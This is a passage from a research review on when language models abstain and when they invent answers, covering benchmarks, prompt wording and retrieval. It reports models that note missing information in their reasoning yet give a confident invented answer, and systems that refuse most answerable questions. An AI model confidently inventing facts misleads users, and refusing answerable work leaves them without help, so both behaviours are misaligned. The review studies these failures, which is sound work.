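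A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention, with clear caveats counted as abstentions. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt includes the label for whether the model being tested should have abstained, which could bias its decision.

The table shows average results for some of the models. A *reasoning model* is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

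| Model | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 75% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 66% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 43% | 80% |

Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as the 8B version, but its abstention recall was only two percentage points higher. The type of question mattered much more. Models abstained almost every time on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never on medical questions from which the researchers had removed all the patient's details. On most datasets, models rarely abstained when a question was answerable.

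Reasoning training reduced abstention recall by 20 points in one pair of models and 28 in the other, while accuracy on answerable questions rose in both. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy improved further, but its abstention recall stayed the same or fell. They suggest that the training rewards confident, definite answers.

A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B only on complete problems and rewarded only correct answers. Its accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 84% to 94%, but its score on problems with a missing premise fell from 22.8 to 8.7. On that measure, a model earns the most credit for asking for the missing information, less for giving a formula that leaves the unknown as a variable, and less again for simply abstaining, and it is penalised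 for inventing values. Training that included incomplete problems, with a reward based on the same ranking, raised the score to 51.7, so reasoning training doesn't have to make models worse at handling missing premises.

### The system prompt in AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested whether a system prompt would help. Theirs is about 300 words long and resembles the prompts of deployed assistants. It contains these instructions:

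- If there isn't enough evidence to answer a question, reply "I don't know" rather than guess.
- If a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a false assumption, question the user and ask for clarification.
- Choose from a list of options only if the question is well specified and there is enough information.
- Your knowledge was last updated in December 2023, and you have no internet access.

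The rest covers matters such as stereotyping, personal opinions and images. In the terms used earlier, the prompt combines permission to abstain, an unanswerable cue and a scope boundary, but doesn't list any gaps.

The prompt increased abstention recall in both standard and reasoning models, without much increase in over-abstention. The researchers show the gain only in charts. They also tested the prompt as a whole, so the result doesn't show which instructions helped.

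They call the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it addresses the underlying problem, which they describe as an inability to reason about uncertainty. If the prompt works, this may not matter to a developer who mainly wants the model to invent fewer prices.

### Models of 2026

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research. Every question included the option "I abstain from answering". The researchers asked each question once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place, and repeated this three times. A model that knows the correct answer should notice when that answer is missing and abstain.

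On average, removing the correct answer increased abstention by only 5 percentage points. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Abstained when the correct answer was present | Abstained when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2% |

These questions are hard, which is part of the explanation. A model that doesn't know the finding can't tell whether it is among the options, and would be right to abstain either way. But this doesn't explain the results for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. The published rates imply that it chose the correct answer about 58% of the time when that answer was available. Some of those choices were probably lucky guesses, but it must have known many of the answers, and it still abstained only 2% of the time when the correct answer was missing. ChatGPT Astra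 was much more selective. When the correct answer was present and Astra answered, it was right about 92% of the time.

These figures are approximate, and no Arctic scientist checked the questions, which language models had written and vetted.

Newer models did better in *EarthRecord* (2026), a test in which they use tools to examine satellite images and answer questions about how land has changed. Twelve of the questions can't be answered from the available evidence, and each model tried these three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of their 36 attempts, Kimi K2.5 in 20, and Gemini 3 Flash in 5.

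However, some models also abstained on questions that had answers. GPT-6 Astra abstained in 39% of its attempts at image-recognition questions, usually without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions on every attempt, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly on all three attempts.

The main change since AbstentionBench seems to be that models now differ more in how often they abstain. Some 2026 models almost never abstain, while others abstain too often. The comparison is rough because the tests are so different. Both 2026 tests also offered abstention as an answer to every question, which itself hints that a question may be unanswerable, so they don't show what models do without such a hint.

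### Removing one detail from a question

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave models no such cue, and their system prompt only said to answer "accurately and concisely". They took 142 factual questions from existing tests and made a second version of each by removing the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Because both versions covered the same topic, differences in topic could not explain the results.

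They tested five models that anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning off or at its lowest level. The table shows the combined results.

| Outcome | Full question | Detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 60% | 32% |
| Wrong answer | 38% | 35% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 2% | 34% |

Each of the five models asked for the missing detail or declined in about a third of cases. In the rest, they answered as though the question were complete. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from 39% to 52%. The share of wrong answers across all questions fell slightly, because the models declined some questions they had got wrong in the full version.

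Some of the shortened questions still contained enough information to suggest the answer, so not every answer to them was a fabrication. But users had little chance of telling which answers were guesses. Across both versions of the questions, 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Models hedged 27% of their wrong answers when the detail was missing and 22% when it was present, a difference that could be due to chance. They stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of 471 answers to the shortened questions. A patient who asks "When is the doctor in?" might therefore get one doctor's hours without learning that the assistant had picked a doctor.

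The figures above correct a scoring error in those Sadi and colleagues first released. Two of the researchers had scored the replies and agreed closely, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. After discovering this, the team reviewed 468 replies with the help of an AI model and relabelled 247 as abstentions. The clinic's developer could easily make the same mistake by marking "Which doctor do you mean?" as a wrong answer.

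The study may underestimate how often models ask for clarification in normal use, because the system prompt told them to answer and they had little or no chance to reason first.

### Failing to notice, or noticing and answering anyway

When a model guesses without comment, it may not have noticed that information was missing, or it may have noticed and guessed anyway. The reply alone doesn't show which. Reasoning models provide more evidence because they write out their steps, so researchers can check whether those steps mention the missing information.

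In the ladder problem from AbstentionBench, the model s1.1 wrote repeatedly that the question didn't give the ladder's length. It then tried several possible lengths, including 5 and 6 metres, and worked backwards from the answer options. Its final answer, 6√2 metres per second, didn't mention the missing length. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, also found that reasoning models can recognise the flaws in unanswerable questions but often fail to abstain.

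Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how common this is. They gave two open reasoning models incomplete questions in maths, history, science and medicine. Another language model read the written reasoning and judged whether it recognised that information was missing. The researchers also recorded whether the final answer was an abstention. They checked 200 abstentions by hand and found that the model had recognised the gap in every one. This means that

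noticed but answered = share noticed − share abstained.

For Qwen3-30B, this is 52.9% − 21.1% = 31.8%.

They then repeated the test with an instruction to check first whether all the necessary information was available. If any was missing, the model had to say so. Otherwise, it had to answer as briefly as possible. The table shows the results for both models.

| Model and prompt | Did not notice | Noticed but answered | Abstained |
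|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, no instruction | 55% | 27% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, told to check | 44% | 4% | 53% |
| Qwen3-30B, no instruction | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B, told to check | 27% | 7% | 66% |

Without the instruction, the models missed about half of the gaps. They noticed roughly another 30% but answered anyway. Failing to notice therefore accounts for about 60% to 67% of the unsupported answers.

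The instruction nearly eliminated cases where the models noticed a gap but answered anyway. It also helped them notice more gaps, although they still missed 44% and 27% of them. On complete questions, the share of correct answers fell by only about three percentage points. So at least part of what Kirichenko and colleagues call an inability to reason about uncertainty is a failure to act on uncertainty the model has already expressed. A prompt can largely correct that failure.

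These percentages are rough estimates. A model may detect a gap without writing about it, or mention a doubt in passing without concluding that the question is unanswerable. The instruction to be brief also shortened the replies by about two thirds or more, which left less room for the models to express doubts and then ignore them. Both models are small by current standards, so the proportions may differ in the leading models of late 2026.

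If the pattern holds more widely, a general instruction to check for missing information handles most of the gaps that a model notices but ignores. The remaining fabrications come mostly from gaps the model doesn't notice, and listing specific gaps is most useful for preventing these.

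## Does naming the missing fact work better than allowing "I don't know"?

None of the experiments below compares a list of gaps with general permission to say "I don't know" on the same questions, so the case for listing gaps rests on analogy. Several experiments vary the prompt's wording while keeping the questions the same, and they show that mentioning abstention at all has a large effect. One of these compares permission to abstain with a cue that a question may be unanswerable, and another compares a scope boundary with no instruction.

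### Mentioning that a question may have no answer

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. Each question came with a passage that might not contain the answer. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0; Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches; and MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. One prompt just asked for an answer. The other added an unanswerable cue, which told the model what to reply if the question was unanswerable.

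The researchers scored abstention with F1, which combines abstention recall (*R*) with precision (*P*), the share of abstentions that were justified:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

A model scores 100 if it abstains on every unanswerable question and no others, and close to 0 if it hardly ever abstains. The table shows the scores without and with the cue.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
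|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11B) | 37 → 92 | 6 → 86 | 8 → 75 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 46 → 92 | 14 → 84 | 7 → 67 |
| OPT-IML (30B) | 44 → 85 | 22 → 85 | 17 → 54 |

The cue had a cost. On answerable questions, the score for answers that exactly matched the reference fell by an average of 7.1%.

Slobodkin and colleagues also used a simple classifier to predict whether a question was answerable from the models' internal activity as they began to answer. Even without the cue, the classifier's F1 was above 75 for every model and question set. Adding the cue made little difference. For Flan-T5 on SQuAD 2.0, F1 was 90 without the cue and 89 with it. So the cue mainly changed how the models used information they already had. In terms of the threshold rule, it seems to have changed the value of abstaining more than the model's estimate of its chance of being right.

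These models are old, but mentioning abstention still has a large effect on newer ones. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested three models on 2,079 questions about scientific images and long documents. They made almost half of the questions unanswerable, for example by hiding a page or covering parts of a diagram. Their standard prompt didn't mention abstention. In their "extreme" version, they warned the model that any wrong answer could have extreme negative impacts and that the developer would go to prison for mistakes, and they told it to say "I Don't Know" if it was unsure.

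| Model and material | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 17% → 71% | 67% → 65% |
| GPT-5, documents | 2% → 54% | 63% → 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, documents | 4% → 38% | 58% → 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, images | 1% → 42% | 61% → 60% |
| GPT-5, images | 5% → 37% | 68% → 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, images | 4% → 18% | 50% → 47% |

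The extreme clause doesn't name the missing fact. It combines permission to abstain with a threat, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. Moon's finding that small models hardly respond to the size of a penalty suggests that the permission matters more. A clinic's developer could therefore try permission alone first, without the threat of prison.

### "If you are unsure" or "if none is correct"

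In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) directly compared permission to abstain with a cue. They removed the correct option from each of 1,118 multiple-choice maths questions. The model could choose one of the remaining wrong options or reply "ABSTAIN".

Every prompt stated the scoring: 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The prompts then differed in one instruction:

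- **Scoring only:** choose whatever maximises the expected score.
- **Permission:** "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN."
- **Cue:** "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN."

To exclude problems that a model couldn't solve anyway, Kim and Jung also reported results for only the questions the model had answered correctly all three times when the correct option was present. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong option on those questions.

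| Model | Scoring only | Permission | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23% | 21% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41% | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31% | 33% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 23% | 14% |
| Average | 36% | 35% | 21% |

The cue worked best for all six models. Permission added almost nothing to the scoring rule, and three models did slightly worse with it.

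Two of GPT-5-mini's replies suggest why permission might fail here. In one, the model correctly summed an infinite series to about 1.582, found that this was no longer an option, and chose 1.618 as the closest. In the other, it correctly worked out that the answer was 3, noted that 3 wasn't listed, and concluded that the intended question was a related one whose answer is 6. Both replies came from the prompt with the cue, so even the better wording didn't prevent them. But a model in this position isn't unsure of its calculation, so an instruction about being unsure doesn't clearly apply, while the cue describes the actual problem.

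The parking question is different because the model has no correct price to compare. If it detects that it would be guessing, "if you are unsure" fits well. The maths results therefore suggest that an instruction works better when it describes the reason for abstaining, but they don't show that a cue always works better than permission.

Kim and Jung also changed the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point and to 2 points, while keeping the cue. No model's rate of wrong choices varied by more than about 1.5 percentage points. This looks like further evidence that models ignore penalties, but the threshold rule gives another explanation. With 4 points for a correct answer and a penalty of *k*, answering is worthwhile when

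4*p* > *k*(1 − *p*), or *p* > *k*/(4 + *k*).

The three penalties give thresholds of 11%, 20% and 33%. A model certain that every option is wrong should abstain at all three. Because every prompt included a penalty, the experiment doesn't show how permission and the cue compare without one.

Kim and Jung's experiment also does not measure over-abstention. They offered "ABSTAIN" only when they had removed the correct option, so a model that always abstained would have scored perfectly.

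The cue was less effective outside maths. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 42% of the time on a smaller set of questions from many subjects, compared with 13% in maths, though the two sets differ in other ways too. The cue also helped some models less when they had to answer without any explanation. Under that condition, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a wrong option 70% of the time instead of 14%, and it solved far fewer of the original problems. Here, the model has to solve the problem to find out whether the cue applies. A statement such as "the correct answer to question 12 is missing" would remove that step, but Kim and Jung didn't test one.

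### Telling the model to look for the gap

A prompt can also tell the model to check for missing information before it answers, which worked well in the experiment by Gu and colleagues.

Madhusudhan and colleagues tested a similar instruction, which told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assess what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer. On images, the model abstained on 63% of unanswerable questions, compared with 42% under the extreme clause, and correctly answered 64% of answerable ones, compared with 60%. On documents, it abstained on 83% of unanswerable questions, compared with 71%, but correctly answered only 46% of answerable ones, compared with 65%. Accuracy on documents may have been lower because a careful search of a long document nearly always finds something that could be missing.

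The timing of the instruction may matter too, especially for reasoning models. Liu and colleagues gave such models maths problems, some of which lacked necessary information. In their ordinary prompt, they already set a scope boundary by telling the model to use only the information provided and make no extra assumptions, and they permitted abstention by telling it to reply "I don't know" if the problem couldn't be solved. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, still abstained on only 16.9% of the unanswerable problems.

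The researchers then added a monitor, a classifier trained to estimate from the model's internal activity whether a problem was unanswerable. They ran it at intervals while the model reasoned. When the estimate passed a threshold, they inserted a new instruction into the reasoning, telling the model that there were signs that "this question may lack sufficient information" and that it should stop and reply "I don't know" if its reasoning depended on missing values or undefined operations. They also cut the reasoning short so that the model had to give its final answer early.

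The combination raised abstention to 60.9%. The table shows what each part did alone. "Ran out of space" means the model was still reasoning when it reached its length limit, often because it kept going over the same doubt.

| What the researchers added | Abstained | Invented an answer | Ran out of space | Correct on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% | 61.9% |
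| Early stopping | 26.1% | 33.4% | 40.5% | 62.3% |
| Instruction | 43.3% | 18.3% | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| Both | 60.9% | 15.7% | 23.4% | 60.9% |

The instruction alone raised abstention by 26.4 percentage points and early stopping alone by 9.2. Together they raised it by 44.0, more than the sum of the two. Early stopping by itself also made this model and the two others in the test invent more answers. A model that has to finish early also needs an instruction that allows "I don't know" as an answer.

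For Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, the instruction raised abstention from 47.2% to 73.6%, and early stopping added less than two percentage points.

The inserted instruction came later than the original prompt, was more forceful, and told the model that this particular problem was probably faulty. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, but it shows that a general permission at the start of a prompt can fail when a later and more specific statement succeeds. The method's small drawbacks also depend on the monitor, since the model sees the instruction only when the classifier suspects that a problem is faulty. A clinic that uses a model through a company's online service usually can't inspect the model's internal activity, so it couldn't copy this method.

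After the intervention, R1-Distill-Llama-8B also gave the correct reason for abstaining on 53% of unanswerable problems, up from 14%. For a patient, "the records don't give a parking price" is more useful than "I don't know", because the patient then knows what to ask reception.

### Describing the kinds of gap

There is little good evidence that describing every kind of unanswerable question in detail helps, even if specific instructions work better than general ones.

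In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied questions that people ask household robots, such as whether the bathroom floor is wet when the robot hasn't seen the bathroom. They had 50 people write 500 questions about videos filmed inside homes, and found that 32.4% couldn't be answered from the videos. They then built a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

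The researchers compared two added prompts. The short one warned the model that a question might require it to abstain, and told it to decide first whether to respond and to give a brief reason if it abstained. The detailed one listed five reasons to abstain: the robot would have to move something, the question could refer to several objects, the answer is a matter of taste, the evidence is missing, or the question rests on a false assumption. Each reason came with a definition, typical phrases and a rule for applying it.

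Wu and colleagues report recall and precision. Because the test has as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones, these also give the share of answerable questions on which a model abstained:

recall × (1/precision − 1).

Without an added prompt, this is 28.6% × (1/0.7685 − 1) = 8.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that answered from recorded views of a home. The table shows the same calculation for the other prompts and for HM-EQA, a system that explores a simulated home before it answers.

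| System and prompt | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, nothing added | 29% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, short prompt | 76% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detailed prompt | 62% | 41% |
| HM-EQA, nothing added | 27% | 21% |
| HM-EQA, short prompt | 82% | 65% |
| HM-EQA, detailed prompt | 99% | 100% |

With the detailed prompt, HM-EQA abstained on 367 of 368 questions, which makes it useless. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better, but both prompts only made it more reluctant to answer, and neither helped it tell the two kinds of question apart. The difference between its abstention rates on the two kinds was about 20 percentage points with nothing added, 18 with the short prompt and 21 with the detailed one.

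This is a much larger drawback than Slobodkin and colleagues found, although their models were also small by current standards. Their classifier showed that those models already had a good internal signal of whether a passage contained the answer, and the cue made them use it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B may lack such a signal for what it sees in a room. A prompt can make a model abstain when it is uncertain, but if that uncertainty is unrelated to the evidence, the model will also decline more questions that the evidence answers.

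Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) also found in *RefusalBench* that models can be good at abstaining without being able to identify the reason. They altered questions and passages to introduce six kinds of fault, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or a false premise, and told models to either answer or reply with the code for the fault. In tests with one passage, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have. But it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions, and when it refused, it chose the right code only 54% of the time. The study had no comparison prompt without the codes, so it isn't clear whether the list of faults caused the unnecessary refusals.

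Madhusudhan and colleagues gave a checklist to a second agent, which reviewed each answer for missing evidence, ambiguity and poor reasoning, and replaced any answer that failed with "I don't know". With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the standard prompt, abstention on unanswerable document questions rose from 17% to 85%, but accuracy on answerable ones fell from 67% to 46%. The researchers had told the reviewer that approving a wrong answer was worse than abstaining, so some of this caution was deliberate.

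All these checklists name kinds of gaps, but not the facts that are missing in the case at hand. The model still has to decide whether the bathroom is out of view or the question is ambiguous. A clinic's equivalent would be a page that describes how records can be incomplete but doesn't mention parking. These results are therefore weak evidence against listing specific gaps, but a good reason not to add general theory about unanswerable questions to a system prompt.

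### Drawing a boundary around the source

A scope boundary describes the available information instead of the possible faults. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested one in a small pilot study. Each question had three parts, and the model received reference material that covered one, two or all of them. For example, someone planning to move to Britain might ask whether they have to pay the immigration health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. In one version, the material covered the first and third parts but not the second.

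The basic prompt only introduced the material. The other prompt also told the model to "answer only from the reference material above" and to point out any part the material did not cover. Mohammadi ran 30 cases five times with each prompt. Another run of Claude Haiku 4.5 judged every part of every reply.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Made a claim about a part the material didn't cover | 71% → 0% | 90% → 6% |
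| Withheld an answer the material did contain | 0% → 0% | 1% → 7% |
| Added an unsupported claim to an answer the material did contain | 25% → 2% | 26% → 8% |

The boundary almost eliminated the first problem, with no visible downside for Claude and a small one for Llama. A stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave similar results for the first row, with the rate falling from 85% to 2% for Claude and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

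The two judges disagreed more about the third row. With the boundary in place, the stricter judge found added claims in 17% of Claude's covered answers and 19% of Llama's. Many of these claims were more definite than the material. For example, a model was told that "many job sites prohibit bots" and answered a question about using one with a plain "No". When the material said that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, a model gave 6.5 as the required score. Mohammadi labelled samples by hand and found these cases hard to judge, so the exact rates are uncertain. Statements about missing information can't do much about this problem, because the model is exaggerating information it has.

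Mohammadi counted any claim that went beyond the material as unsupported, even a true one, so an unsupported claim in this study isn't always a fabrication. Many of the questions concerned British immigration rules and university admissions, which the models' training data probably covered. The results therefore mostly show that models follow an instruction to leave out what they may know. They don't show how often the same instruction would stop a model from inventing a price it never learned.

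The study also has no condition with only permission to abstain, so it can't show whether the boundary works better than "say so if you don't know". The boundary sentence both limits the source and specifies how the model should reply when the source doesn't contain the answer. Mohammadi cites a related result by Setiawan (2026), who found that explicitly telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading.

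### Marking the gap itself

The closest evidence on naming the missing fact comes from a different task. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can detect that information has been left out of a document. Models do poorly, especially when there are fewer omissions, but they do substantially better when a placeholder marks each omission.

The benchmark's suggested explanation is that a model draws on earlier parts of its context through *attention*, and it can't attend to a sentence about parking that isn't there. A placeholder gives the model text to attend to. The words "no parking prices" in a system prompt should help in the same way.

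The analogy is limited because *AbsenceBench* asks the model to find omissions, whereas a patient asks a question and expects an answer. A model might see that parking prices are missing and still guess a price, as reasoning models often did in the experiments by Gu and colleagues. A placeholder also sits where the missing text would have been, while a list of gaps may be several pages away from the relevant record.

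Madhusudhan and colleagues provide a second analogy, because their unanswerable questions differ in how obvious the gap is. They broke down the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it was given the extreme clause and told to reason step by step.

| What made the question unanswerable | Abstained |
|---|---|
| **Documents** | |
| Evidence hidden or removed | 86% |
| Numbers or tables altered | 71% |
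| Question about a time the document doesn't cover | 65% |
| Contradictory information added | 38% |
| **Images** | |
| Question rewritten to need information that isn't available | 79% |
| Several interpretations possible | 46% |
| Image blurred or darkened | 43% |
| Image partly covered or cropped | 26% |

The researchers conclude that models abstain when the structure of the input makes the gap obvious, such as when a page is missing or a question asks about something that doesn't exist. When the input contains damaged or conflicting evidence, models try to recover an answer from it.

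This supports the idea of making gaps explicit, with one exception. The model abstained on only 26% of the images that were partly covered or cropped, even though a black rectangle over part of a diagram is easy to see. A likely reason is that the rectangle shows that something is missing, but not that the answer was underneath it. The rest of the diagram may still seem to offer enough for a guess. "No parking prices" is clearer because it specifies what is missing. However, this comparison rests on only 80 images, and the study didn't test a written label such as "the structure in question is hidden".

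Prompts can contain many other markers for missing information, such as "not documented" in a patient's notes, an empty phone number field on a form, or a system prompt's statement that web search is switched off. None of the experiments described here compares these markers with leaving the gap unmarked. "Not documented" resembles the placeholders in *AbsenceBench*, so it will probably help. An empty field is more ambiguous, because it could mean that the patient has no phone, that nobody asked, or that the software failed to load the number.

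The clinic's developer could run the missing comparison with four prompts: one that permits the model to abstain, one that lists the gaps, one that does both, and one that does neither. The threshold rule predicts that doing both will work best, because it changes both the model's estimate and the payoff.

The list should cover only half of the unanswerable questions. Results on that half would show whether naming a gap helps, and results on the other half would show whether a partial list does harm, for example by leading the model to assume that the records cover every topic not on the list. The answerable questions would show whether the list makes the model's other answers worse.

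Thirty unanswerable questions would be too few for this. With 15 of them on the list, suppose abstention on those rises from 70% to 90%. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1)/15) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points, so a rise of 20 points could easily be due to chance. With 100 listed gaps, the standard error falls to about 5.5 points, which is small enough to detect a rise of that size.

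## Does retrieval prevent invention, and do documents that state a gap help?

Listing a gap lets a model know that a fact is missing but doesn't supply it. If the fact exists somewhere, retrieval may find it by adding documents to the model's context. Retrieval clearly produces more correct answers, but it is less clear that it prevents fabrication, because searches sometimes fail and a failed search often looks much like a successful one.

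### How retrieval works

Suppose the clinic's records grow to thousands of pages, too many to include in every prompt. A typical retrieval system handles them in five steps:

1. Software cuts the documents into short passages, often of about 100 words.
2. A small model converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The stored passages and embeddings form the index.
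3. When a patient asks a question, the assistant writes a search query, and the software converts the query into an embedding too.
4. The software ranks the passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's, and puts the top few (perhaps three or five) into the model's context.
5. The model answers, searches again or abstains.

Other systems rank passages by the words they share with the query.

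The fourth step returns passages whether or not any of them contains the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, contrast this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it doesn't hold the requested page. If a patient asks what parking costs, the clinic's system might return directions for drivers, a list of vaccination prices and the opening hours. All three are related to the question, but none gives the price or indicates that no price is on record.

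### What a failed search leaves open

A search may find no parking price for at least three reasons. The clinic may never have published one. It may have published one on a notice that nobody added to the index. Or the notice may be in the index but have ranked fourth, when the system passes only the top three passages to the model. The model can truthfully say "I couldn't find a price" in all three cases, but "the records contain no price" would be false in the third.

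A scope boundary, such as the instruction in Google's strict grounding template to answer only from the supplied text, has the same weakness in retrieval. It limits the model to whatever the latest search returned, so a badly worded query can make a recorded fact look missing.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether models know when a failure to find something justifies answering "no". In one of their examples, the question is whether any paper at a conference has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown. It is also unknown if the list is a complete index of the main track only, because the question covers all tracks. With *S*(*q*) for the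 scope of the question and *S*(*E*) for the scope of the evidence, "no" is justified when

the evidence is complete for *S*(*E*), and *S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*).

The researchers wrote 2,500 pairs of examples that differed only in how they described the source, and built more examples from real conference proceedings and drug labels. Models from three families often wrongly answered "no" from partial sources. They did worst when the source was partial by nature but the text didn't say so, as is usual with search results. Prompt changes that reduced wrong "no" answers mostly increased unnecessary "unknown" answers.

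A statement that the clinic's list of doctors is complete is useful only if the search returns it with the whole list. If the software splits the page in two, the assistant may see only three of the doctors and conclude that there are no others.

Searching for exact words makes a failed search easier to recognise, because a search for a required word returns nothing if no passage contains it. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three sets. A model that searched with strict word requirements declined to answer 83% of these questions and answered 8% wrongly, compared with 77% and 13% for a model whose search could also return loosely related passages.

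### Does search make models abstain less?

A model that can search may keep looking for an answer that doesn't exist. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Duke University, tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Of the unanswerable questions, 146 had no known answer, 192 had a false premise and 256 were underspecified. The researchers matched these with answerable questions of similar length and subject, so that models couldn't tell them apart by topic. Each search returned three passages from Wikipedia, and a model could search up to ten times.

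On average, search raised the share of answerable questions that models got right from 55.5% to 68.8%, and lowered abstention recall from 54.7% to 47.7%. These are changes of 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%.

The nine published scores for abstention without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%, so the loss is 5.9 points, smaller than it first appears. Nearly two thirds of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B.

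| Models | Answer accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| All nine, recalculated | 55.5% → 68.8% | 53.6% → 47.7% |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% → 54.2% | 60.8% → 27.5% |
| The other eight | 58.0% → 70.7% | 52.7% → 50.2% |

For the other eight models, search raised accuracy by about 13 points and lowered abstention recall by 2.5 points. The change in abstention recall ranged from a loss of 5.9 points for GPT-4o-mini to a gain of 0.5 for Kimi-K2. With search, the eight models abstained just as often on questions that nobody can answer, and about 4 points less often on each of the other two kinds of question.

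Search can mislead a model when a question is underspecified. When a user asked Llama 3.2 3B "Who was playing when the shooting started?" without search, it asked which shooting the user meant. With search, it found a report of a 2004 nightclub shooting and named the band on stage. The answer was accurate for that event, but the model had no reason to think the user meant it. Search can also weaken a correct abstention. Kimi-K2 first replied that nobody has verified a location for Atlantis, but after one search it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania.

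When Xie and colleagues gave the reasoning model o4-mini its own search tool and raised the limit from 0 to 19 searches, its abstention recall fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, while its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about 7 searches. Abstention recall also varied with the source, averaging 50.2% across six models with a current copy of Wikipedia and 46.5% with live web search, where speculative answers are easier to find.

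The researchers also placed the same question at the end of conversations of up to nine turns with GPT-4o-mini. When the earlier questions all had answers, the model abstained less often on the last one as the conversation grew longer. When none did, abstention held steady or rose slightly. A patient who has just received five correct answers from the clinic's assistant may therefore be more likely to get an invented parking price, though the evidence comes from one older model.

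### Documents that state a gap

A search can also return *negative evidence*, meaning a document that indicates the answer is unknown or the question is faulty, such as an encyclopedia article that calls Atlantis fictional. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the passages that models retrieved for unanswerable questions as "negative" if they were negative evidence and "positive" otherwise. They then grouped the questions by the mix of labels. The table shows the range across six models.

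| Passages retrieved | Abstention recall |
|---|---|
| Only positive | 16–20% |
| At least as many positive as negative | 36–57% |
| More negative than positive | 72–84% |
| Only negative | 89–99% |

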